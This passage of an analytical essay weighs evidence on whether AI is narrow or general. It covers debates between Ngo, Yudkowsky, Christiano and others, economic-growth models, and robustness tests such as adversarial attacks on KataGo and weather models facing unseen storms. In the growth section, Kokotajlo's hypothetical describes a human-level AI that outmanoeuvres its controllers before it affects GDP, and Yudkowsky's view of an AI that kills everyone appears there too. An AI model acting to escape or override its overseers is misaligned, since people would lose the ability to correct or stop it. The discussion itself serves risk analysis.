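| Mathematics | Like Go, and so within reach of shallow methods, though it would need new techniques | Shallower than science, perhaps not as shallow as Go, and not yet fallen |
| Talking about advanced science | GPT-4 might well do better than a dull person | GPT-3 was far behind a person at the 10th percentile |
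| Writing correct new science papers | Could not see how training on existing papers would lead to credible new hypotheses | Pretty sure that GPT-4 would not, and largely "nope" for a GPT-5 that was only a larger GPT-3 |
| Designing nanotechnology | Clever combinations of narrow systems would do more and more of the work | Unlikely by shallow methods before general AI |

Their views on mathematics were close. Yudkowsky had already described how a shallow system might prove a hard open conjecture by learning a huge stock of proof patterns through self-play and relying on memory and search instead of abstraction. He called this plausible but not certain. The method is roughly AlphaZero's, with a proof checker in place of the rules of Go. AI has since advanced very quickly in mathematics that a program can check.

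Yudkowsky was less sure about science than the table suggests. He was troubled that people could now buy shallow thinking in larger quantities than ever, and he could not absolutely rule out a scientist who has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. The later record is more mixed in science than in mathematics, so his forecast for science is harder to score.

### Shallow task or deep system?

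If an AI produced correct new science, Ngo could say that science was shallower than Yudkowsky thought, and Yudkowsky could say that the system had become deep. Yudkowsky had already said that if training on papers ever worked, the system was probably no longer shallow enough to be safe. He interpreted GPT-3 in both ways, partly as evidence that AI was moving faster than he had expected and partly as evidence that its tasks needed less depth.

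Both readings are reasonable, and a single success cannot show which is right, because no one knows the depth of either the task or the system. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the skills AI acquires surprisingly early will tend to be the ones whose depth people had overestimated. This is true, but it makes his view compatible with nearly any individual surprise.

To avoid this, the two sides would have to agree on several things before the result comes in, including the task and who judges it. Ngo noticed that well-reviewed papers by a narrow AI would not count against Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky thought little of peer review. Yudkowsky recalled that three MIT students had already fooled scientific publishers with computer-generated papers.

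They also need a ranking of skills by depth. Yudkowsky came close to giving one when he said he would be astonished if keeping up with the frontier of human mathematics proved harder than developing nanotechnology. A ranking made in advance can turn out to be wrong, which makes it more useful than judging each skill's depth after AI has learned it.

Someone must also record what the system trained on and how close that was to the test. One way to do this is to train a system only on text written before a certain date and ask it to make discoveries that came later. If the gap is short, the older text may already contain most of the thinking behind a discovery, so the judges should choose discoveries that needed many further ideas, each building on the last.

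Finally, there has to be a sign of depth other than the disputed skill, and Chollet's ratio could provide one. After a system has learned mathematics, researchers could measure how much experience it needs to become competent in an unrelated subject. If it still needs thousands of times more than a person, shallow methods were probably enough for mathematics. If it now needs about as much as a person, Yudkowsky's reading becomes much more likely. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky had no agreed measure of this kind. When Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about AI's abilities before general AI, nothing much came to Yudkowsky's mind.

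### Is there a core at all?

Yudkowsky expected skills to come together partly because he thought that people who do not know how thinking works will imagine abilities as more separate than they are, just as someone who cannot see inside a watch may not guess that one battery drives both hands. Ngo thought that ignorance also leads people to lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears and assumed that any thinking being must both see and hear. Because ignorance can cause either mistake, ignorance alone does not show whether there is a core.

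*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the most extreme position, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Its main analogy is with computers. A machine that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, differs in kind from one that falls just short. On this view, people are similarly universal because they can form new concepts at any level, from particles to markets.

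The essay argues that language models do not have general intelligence. If you tell one that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the name before. The essay's explanation is that the model has stored a procedure for sums, with empty slots for a variable's name and value. Larger procedures for doing mathematics or philosophy work the same way, and only gradient descent can add new ones. Today's models have so many that it is hard to find a problem they have no stored procedure for solving. The essay therefore accepts that outsiders can hardly tell whether such a model has general intelligence.

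This is a serious weakness in a theory that predicts a sharp difference. The analogy is doubtful too. Very simple machines can carry out any computation, and the essay itself calls this a low bar. Universality guarantees that a suitable program exists but does not determine how quickly a learner will find it, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* argues from the other side that, if true generality did not exist, there should be parts of reality that no state of a human brain could count as understanding. There may be such parts, but people would have trouble noticing them.

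*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to a podcast interview, argues that powerful thinking needs no special machinery and comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. Researchers designed the transformer for language, but with almost no changes it learned to recognise images, process sound and navigate games. Human brains probably differ from those of other primates mainly in scale. When people meet something unfamiliar, they can change their own training data by reading a book, asking someone or running an experiment. The essay expects AI to improve smoothly but unevenly, and notes that GPT-4 beat most people in many exams but could not reliably count the words in a sentence.

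If this view is right, narrow training has no fixed limit, but going further takes more and more resources. The argument about samples still holds, because a simple learner needs data from somewhere, but the data might come from many neighbouring subjects instead of the one in question. Smooth growth in size does not rule out a threshold. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that apparently smooth systems often contain thresholds, and that the spread of communication or culture may have been one for humans. Ngo agreed that a sharp cultural shift explains part of the human rise, but doubted that AI training would repeat it.

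### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

A common argument for expecting general AI soon is that self-play produces unlimited data, so learning need never stop. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that playing against a copy of oneself is a weak form of self-play, and that the kinds evolution and children use are far richer and contain more structural ideas. Having one useful version of self-play therefore doesn't mean having its full power. Experience with seven-player Diplomacy supports his view, since self-play alone prepared agents badly for playing with outsiders.

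He also argued that when a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they expected, but fail to conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they had thought. He called this second conclusion the missing update. When a person writes sensible sentences about an advanced branch of mathematics, we infer that they could recognise its structures in a new setting. He argued that this inference fails for systems trained on tasks that are short, easy to score and have many examples.

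In 2025 Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated this in a written dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski put the chance of self-improving general AI by about 2030 at 50 to 60 per cent. Benson-Tilsen thought there was a less than 4 per cent chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to it by then.

Demski had begun with an argument similar to Ngo's about coincidence. He argued that successive language models had risen from the writing level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate student, and that it would be odd if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn from text written by humans, which is a good reason for progress to stop there. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it. The objection also bears on Ngo's version, because a limit near human ability would not be a coincidence for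 models that learn from human examples.

Demski then argued that later training methods can reach further than text prediction, which is limited to what people can write in quantity. Training on human ratings can reach what people can recognise as good, and training with automatic checkers can reach whatever a program can verify, which may be far beyond human performance. Beyond these he saw the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, everything that follows from combining what people already know. He admitted that the models of the time were nowhere near it. They could explain a field of mathematics like a good textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. He thought that better training, larger models or both might fix this.

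Benson-Tilsen doubted that language models' ideas are originary, meaning that the thinker arrives at them without copying, even if others had them before. Children, he said, mostly work out the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word to it, while language models do not. Demski cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a name to concepts it already had. Demski complained that this was like finding God in the gaps of science, because one can always pick whatever AI has not yet done and call it fundamental.

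That charge is fair if the line keeps moving, but Benson-Tilsen also had a reason for drawing his. Mathematicians publish proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts and discarded ideas that led to them, so a network trained on the published record gets the results of discovery but very little of the process. Demski agreed that the record leaves much out, but thought models could still pick up enough of the process. They agreed that the crux was probably whether the important ingredients are present in the training data and in the kinds of network people are likely to build soon.

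Benson-Tilsen repeated his prediction that language models would probably not do three things in the next few years. They would not, on their own, do insightful science or come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as those people invent. They would also not match the models of the day with 300 times less training data, a figure he later thought should have been 1,000 or 3,000. He had in mind a training set of about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40.

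The prediction about data efficiency is the most useful of the three because anyone can check it without judging what counts as insight. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers had brought networks to about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, using roughly as much language as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because that level is so low. Demski replied that he had earlier thought transformers cannot represent human concepts and so have to memorise many more cases, and that this view would have ruled out reaching even GPT-2's level with that much data.

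## The argument over economic impact, 2018 to 2025

To measure how efficiently a system learns, researchers need the system and a record of its training. World output is easier to obtain because statisticians publish it every year. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, expected world output to complete a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

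Either would be extraordinary. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of just under 3 per cent a year, while doubling in four years would take 19 per cent a year. Christiano still called his scenario a slow takeoff, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used "slow" only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. By Bostrom's definitions, Christiano's takeoff would probably be moderate.

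### Christiano's reasons

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. Growth would pass through 30 per cent a year on its way to 3,000 per cent. He thought the profit motive would keep each advance small. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier half as much money would have bought an AI that could transform the economy. Its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months, so someone would have built it.

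The step from chimpanzees to humans is an awkward case for this argument, because a modest change in the brain had an immense effect. Christiano answered that developers try to make every AI as useful as they can, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. If general ability helps, he argued, developers will build it in as soon as they can, while it is still weak.

In a later session, which she published with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who also forecast AI progress, explained Christiano's view with an analogy to aircraft. The Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk did nothing for the travel industry, and aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment. On Christiano's view, early successes such as AlexNet were AI's first flight, and we are now in the decades of investment.

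### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued about it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that powerful technologies have slightly weaker predecessors, but denied that the predecessors have slightly weaker effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was an almost critical pile that produced very little power. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons is k times the size of the last. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if k = 0.999 and grows by the same factor if k = 1.001. If AI that improves AI works like this, a tiny technical step could have an enormous effect.

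Christiano replied that people already improve AI at some pace. He expected AI to overtake them when it could improve AI about as fast as they could, so the first doublings of its usefulness would take roughly a year rather than seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI research.

Ngo had suggested that AI's impact would rise smoothly because people would fill in whatever AI could not do. Yudkowsky agreed that people would do this, but took it as a reason to expect little effect on GDP. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that early AI would add one new ability to industries that otherwise ran on human labour, and that companies would take the profit from that and not attempt anything more ambitious. This argument does not depend on chain reactions.

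He also thought regulation would prevent much of the gain. By 2021 researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went on approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed up the process. AI could design better houses, but in many places building them is illegal. A perfect translator would remove only the language barrier to trade and migration. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay on trend, at what he took to be about 5 per cent a year, until a general AI could act without going through the human economy. He thought it would then kill everyone, without a period of very fast growth first.

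Christiano replied by listing things AI could help people make, including factories, solar panels, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky pointed out that rich countries copy one another's restrictions very consistently, for instance on immigration. Christiano's point seems stronger for traded goods, because one willing country can supply the rest, and Yudkowsky's for housing and medicine, which need local permission and make up a large part of people's spending.

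Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to betting on whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until the world ended. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10 per cent growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Such growth was still possible under Yudkowsky's own model, since ordinary gradient descent might spread through enough separate industries.

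Christiano expects fast growth before the most powerful AI, so on his view slow growth suggests that such AI is not close. But if Yudkowsky is right that growth will stay slow whether general AI is fifty years away or one, slow growth is almost no evidence of how close it is.

Yudkowsky also did not think that a large AI industry would settle the matter. Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without being general. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised, because people could build a good deal with gradient descent wherever self-play or huge datasets were available. He imagined self-driving cars, a much better version of the programming model Codex, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry, which would be roughly a thousandth of world output.

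Christiano complained that a view which allows almost anything should lose credit whenever the boring outcome happens. He expected the value of Codex to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. If it did, he would deserve more credit than someone who had thought stagnation, steady growth and a huge jump were all quite possible, because he had given that outcome a higher probability. This is a fair way to score forecasts, but it does not help much in telling narrow AI from general AI, since either could produce smooth revenue growth.

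### General AI without growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that general AI might exist for years before output accelerated. This was a step toward a conclusion about the "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI lead to both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays.

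Speeding up the world economy probably requires AI that can do many jobs more cheaply than people, and then years of designing products and building factories. But a single very clever system might be able to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo also noted that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and did not really pick up until about 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy.

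He constructed two scenarios in which Christiano's test would mislead:

- A government requisitions its country's computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for every hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres the people trying to control it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow, although it gave almost no warning.
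- Several years pass between the invention of useful AI and its spread through the economy. Weaker systems are already very profitable, and everybody is alarmed. But research races ahead during the delay, so growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300. The takeoff counts as fast, although people had plenty of warning.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent, before growth visibly rose, and that by then it might be able to do the dangerous ones too. He conceded that the point of no return could equally come years after growth accelerates. Both sides are guessing about the order in which AI will acquire skills. Kokotajlo also agreed that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly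 better indicator than GDP. It moves earlier than GDP, but it includes investors' hopes. Yudkowsky had pointed out to Christiano that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel.

The first scenario matters more than the point of no return for telling narrow AI from general AI. The $10,000-an-hour system in that scenario is general, but anyone watching only GDP figures would miss it. Some of Kokotajlo's routes to disaster involve only persuasion tools, or people using weaker AI systems badly, so danger is no better a sign of generality than growth is.

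### Growth without general AI

Economic output might also soar because of a narrow AI, even one that couldn't hold a conversation. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen reserved the term general AI for systems that learn how to work things out and use what they learn to reshape the world, as humanity has done. He added that a fairly narrow AI could also transform the world if it only searched through arrangements of atoms and found a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. Yudkowsky thought that shallow methods were unlikely to get this far.

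In 2023 Benson-Tilsen thought that language models should already be able to earn a lot of money, but he put the chance of general AI in the next 10 to 15 years at only 3 to 10 per cent. On his view the two are consistent, because the models learn many partial concepts from large amounts of text, and customers will pay for the results. He treated revenue mainly as a reason to expect continued investment in AI, which makes later breakthroughs more likely, rather than as a sign that a breakthrough has happened.

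### How much growth figures can tell us

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. Take two hypotheses, that the most advanced AI in the world is narrow and that it is general. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | narrow) / P(evidence | general)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. An observation about equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio near 1, so it barely changes the odds, however striking it is. The probabilities below are illustrative, not measured, and each row starts from even odds.

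| Observation | Probability if AI is narrow | Probability if AI is general | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of growth under 3 per cent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54 per cent narrow |
| The same, if general AI usually speeds up growth, as Christiano expects | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83 per cent narrow |
| The same, if general AI has no effect until it bypasses the economy, as Yudkowsky expects | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50 per cent narrow |
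| Two years of growth above 10 per cent | 0.01 | 0.30 | 97 per cent general |

In the first row the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The ratios for ten such years can't simply be multiplied together, because the years are not independent. If general AI exists but regulation or high prices keep it out of the economy this year, the same obstacles will probably be there next year, so the tenth slow year adds hardly any evidence. Multiplying the ratios anyway would give about 5.6 and overstate the chance of narrow AI, at 85 per cent.

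The ratio in the last row is 30 to 1 in favour of general AI. Someone who had put the probability of general AI at 10 per cent would raise it to 77 per cent. The two-year requirement also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about a rebound from a recession. Fast growth would therefore be much better evidence than slow growth, if the 0.01 is about right.

Such evidence might come late, however. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output starts at 1.4 per cent of human output and triples every year while human output grows by 3 per cent, total output grows by 6, 11, 24, 54 and 102 per cent in five successive years. Output more than doubles over the first four years, so Christiano would be right and the takeoff would count as slow. But it takes until the end of the third year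 to see two years of growth above 10 per cent. One year later AI produces as much as all of humanity, and in the year after that the economy doubles.

### How far narrow AI could raise output

The 0.01 in the table assumes that narrow AI almost never produces fast growth. Economists have a simple rule for estimating its effect when the changes are small:

gain in output ≈ cost saving × share of output affected

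If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30 per cent, and those tasks account for 5 per cent of output, output rises by about 1.5 per cent. The rise happens once, and the economy does not keep growing faster afterwards. Spread over ten years, it adds 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 points a year over a decade.

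For large changes the rule breaks down, because tasks depend on one another. A house needs plans, permits, bricks and someone to lay them, and a million free plans do not make up for a missing bricklayer. A common way of representing this is

Y = [a/A + (1−a)/B]^(−1)

Here Y is output, a is the share of tasks that AI improves, A is how much of that work gets done, and B is how much of all other work gets done. Y, A and B are measured relative to today, so all three now equal 1. In the small example, a is 0.05, B stays at 1 and A rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43. The formula gives Y = 1.015, the same 1.5 per cent.

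If AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive and nobody changes jobs, Y = 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. At a hundred times as productive, Y is 1.98. If the tasks become free, the first term in the denominator becomes zero and Y is exactly 2. Output has doubled and cannot rise further, because the other half of the work limits it. Nearly all spending then goes to the half that AI has not improved.

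The workers whose tasks have been automated can move to the remaining work, though. If they all do, and are as good at it as the people already there, B doubles to 2 and Y becomes 2/0.5, or 4. Output then levels off again however much the automated half improves, so someone looking only at output could not tell a system that is competent at those tasks from one that is far better at them.

With the same assumptions, AI that made a share a of all tasks free would multiply output by 1/(1−a)² once workers had moved. If it made nine tasks in ten free, output would be multiplied by 100. So the ceiling on narrow AI is low only if it does a modest share of the work, and a large collection of narrow systems might do a great deal. The speed of the rise also matters. A fourfold rise over forty years is an average of only 3.5 per cent a year. Over eight years, it would average 19 per cent a year, and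 the economy would double every four years without general AI.

Regulation and the time people need to retrain make the eight-year version unlikely, but perhaps not as unlikely as 1 in 100. If the probability of two years above 10 per cent under narrow AI is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the probability that the AI is general, in the final row of the table, falls from 97 to 75 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many tasks narrow systems can learn, which was the subject of Ngo and Yudkowsky's argument about skills.

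The formula also assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If people would accept more and more of the free half in place of the other half, there would be no ceiling.

### When machines can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) studied an economy with general AI, which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computation. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing, and he suggests energy, food, logistics and science as examples. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, judging and possibly academic economics. In his model, as computing power grows without limit, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some supplementary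 work.

The half-and-half formula shows why this removes the ceiling. If computers can do both halves, twice as much computing power doubles both A and B, and output doubles. The next doubling has the same effect. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo shows that output becomes

Y = k · (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and k is the output from each unit. People and machines no longer limit one another, and their contributions simply add up. Over time output grows as fast as Q does, so 30 per cent more computing power every year would eventually mean 30 per cent growth. Labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), shrinks towards zero. Total wages do not fall below their level before AI, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources.

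Automated science raises the growth rate further, to g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With g at 30 per cent and β at 3, for example, the economy would grow by 40 per cent a year. Restrepo finds no explosion to infinity unless computing power explodes. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, and people in an economy growing by 40 per cent a year would have the means and the motive to build chips faster.

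His equation has the same form as the sum of human and AI output in the tripling example. While Q is small compared with H, output is hardly more than people produce by themselves, so general AI could exist without visible growth. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. If a general AI needed as much computation as a brain, the computers of 2023 could have run 1,000 to 100,000 of them, in a world of eight billion people. A program may need far less computation than a brain, and the stock of chips has grown since, but general AI could still arrive before there was enough hardware for it to raise GDP noticeably.

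Restrepo distinguishes two paths to full automation. On the first, computing power is plentiful and software takes over each job as soon as it can do it. On the second, software can already do the jobs but takes them over only as computing power becomes available, starting with the work that needs the least. AI might then be doing half the work because chips are scarce, although it could in principle do all of it. GDP that year could look the same as it would with narrow AI that was unable to do the rest. The figures would diverge later, because more chips would raise output on the second path, while narrow AI would have reached its limit.

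Sytsma simulated a similar contrast for 2025 to 2045 under many different assumptions. In his Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never fully replaces them. In his Agent World, AI systems can do the work of people, including research, and companies can make as many copies as their computing power allows. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its output was about 3.6 times as large, although Sytsma's report also gives the figure as about three times. In some runs Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. A steady lead of 3.8 points over twenty years would make output only about 2.1 times as large, so a minority of runs with extreme growth seems to raise the average a good deal.

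Tool World grew only about 0.2 points faster than the baseline, close to Acemoglu's estimate. In about 2 per cent of the runs it outgrew Agent World, because the agents in those runs were inefficient and had little computing power. A 2.6-point gap is hard to see in a single year, because a recession or recovery can change growth by as much, but over ten years it would make output about 29 per cent larger.

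Much of the gap comes from the set-up. Sytsma himself says the result is unsurprising, because he defined Tool World so that human population growth limits its growth. He also assumes that developers make the agents safe and that the transition costs little, so his results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Tool World includes both the case in which AI is never able to replace people and the case in which it is never allowed to, so a government that confined a fully general AI to assisting human workers would get the growth of Tool World.

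## Tests for understanding beneath high scores, 2019 to 2026

Economic growth figures depend on what people allow AI to do, so measuring what a system could do requires testing it directly. Ordinary tests draw their questions from the same source as the training data, so researchers have looked for less familiar questions in Go, weather, chemistry, astronomy and specially invented puzzles.

### The attack on KataGo

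KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

The researchers trained their attacker from random weights by having it play frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because imitating KataGo's would have made it an ordinary strong player. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero would. The attacker's search instead ran KataGo's network on KataGo's turns, so it planned around the moves KataGo was likely to make. This required being able to run KataGo on any position, but not having its weights. A random network always loses to KataGo, so the attacker first played early versions from KataGo's training. As its win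 rate rose, the researchers moved it on to later versions and then to KataGo with deeper search.

The first attacker won by exploiting the scoring rules for computer Go. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. A game ends when both players pass, and the rules then denied KataGo the territory, although human players would normally have agreed that the stones were dead. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, but it lost 1,000 games out of 1,000 once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early.

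A second attacker, trained against the repaired program with about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, found a weakness in how KataGo plays. A Go player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then closes in on the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

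| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games |
| 1 million simulations | 82 per cent of 50 games |
| 10 million simulations | 72 per cent of 50 games |

The first two rows are for the repaired program and the others are for the original, which lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million simulations, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on a very good home computer.

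KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of its games against the attacker, which gives it an average score of about −0.95 if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Perfect play would average at least 0 when the players take turns to start, so KataGo's exploitability is close to the maximum of 1, and its self-play had evidently not converged. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacker, so the three form a cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade as players of games like Go became stronger.

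Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. On the online server KGS he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the fault is not unique to KataGo.

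### Why the defences helped only in part

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions where a ring was in danger. The attacker's win rate fell to almost zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about 50 per cent to its training compute. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 simulations, still by attacking rings but in a slightly different way.

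*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested Wu's defence in later versions of KataGo, which had practised on rings for longer. A new attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 simulations. Another found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier board positions. This attacker won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations.

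The researchers also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained an attacker against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The defence had therefore made attacks trained with little computing much less effective against deep search.

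Wu suspected that the network's design was to blame. Like AlexNet, KataGo applies small filters all over its input, and it may use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, which misleads it about large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a transformer instead. It won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78 per cent of its games against an adapted version of the ring attack.

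Self-play is now the most likely cause, though the fault may lie in neural networks more generally. KataGo rarely sets this trap when it plays itself, so it normally trains on few examples. But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the defended versions had plenty. They could handle the rings they had practised on but lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. Go players find these differences trivial, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by shallow learning, and it appeared in a program that generalises very well across the positions good players create.

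### Blind spots in people

One reply is that people would do no better under the same attack. They fall for optical illusions, and Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes to images, designed to mislead neural networks, also shift human judgements. The attack on KataGo also relied on thousands of chip-days of practice against a frozen copy of the program, which is impossible with a human professional. Professionals may have equally odd weaknesses that nobody has found, just as KataGo's went unnoticed through three years of public use.

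The reply is right that one bizarre defeat does not separate machines from people, but it is less convincing about the repeated defeats that followed. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for the trick in the next game, while KataGo, whose weights stay fixed between games, lost the same way hundreds of times. That difference is partly a design choice, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while the attacker is still learning. But even extensive extra training protected KataGo less than being told about the trick protects a person.

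A successful attack proves that a fault exists, and trying to repair the fault shows how many examples that takes. A failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might succeed.

### Weather models without the strongest storms

Researchers can test how a weather model handles unfamiliar conditions by leaving some weather out of its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned model of the same broad kind as GraphCast, on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another with every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5 removed, the top three on the usual five-step scale. They then had both versions forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

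The two copies were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary test would have given them similar scores. But the copy trained without strong storms could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. It had learned from many weaker storms but could not apply this to stronger ones. The equations in conventional models, by contrast, hold at any wind speed.

Other copies were trained without strong storms from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, and could still forecast category 5 storms there with some skill. They had evidently applied what they learned from strong storms in other oceans. The group's later work on the Dubai floods of April 2024 fits this. GraphCast forecast the rainfall eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest in the training data for that region. The researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the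 training data, and found no sign that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker ones.

Learned weather models have trouble with storms that behave unusually, as well as with unusually strong ones. Pangu-Weather, another of these models, predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024. But according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), it did poorly on the rare storms that turn abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

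Newer models are better at cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them, including GenCast, on 178 storms. The two operational models improved on ECMWF's conventional set of forecasts by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. However, their forecast storm strengths stayed close to those in ERA5, the reanalysis used for their original training, even after further training on ECMWF's operational data. These gains are compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding, since a model can forecast storms like those in its training data very well and still fail on one stronger than any of them.

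Removing part of the training data is the cleanest of these experiments, because the researchers know exactly what the network never saw. But they have to retrain the model for each part they remove, which is expensive, and impractical for the largest language models.

### Proteins with impossible binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, will sit in a protein. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 came within 2 ångströms of the true position in 80.5 per cent of cases, and in 93.2 per cent when researchers specified the binding pocket. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cites these figures but warns that doubts persist about overlap between the test and training data.

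A pocket holds a molecule partly because their shapes match and partly because opposite charges attract. The energy between two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance d is proportional to

q₁ · q₂ / d

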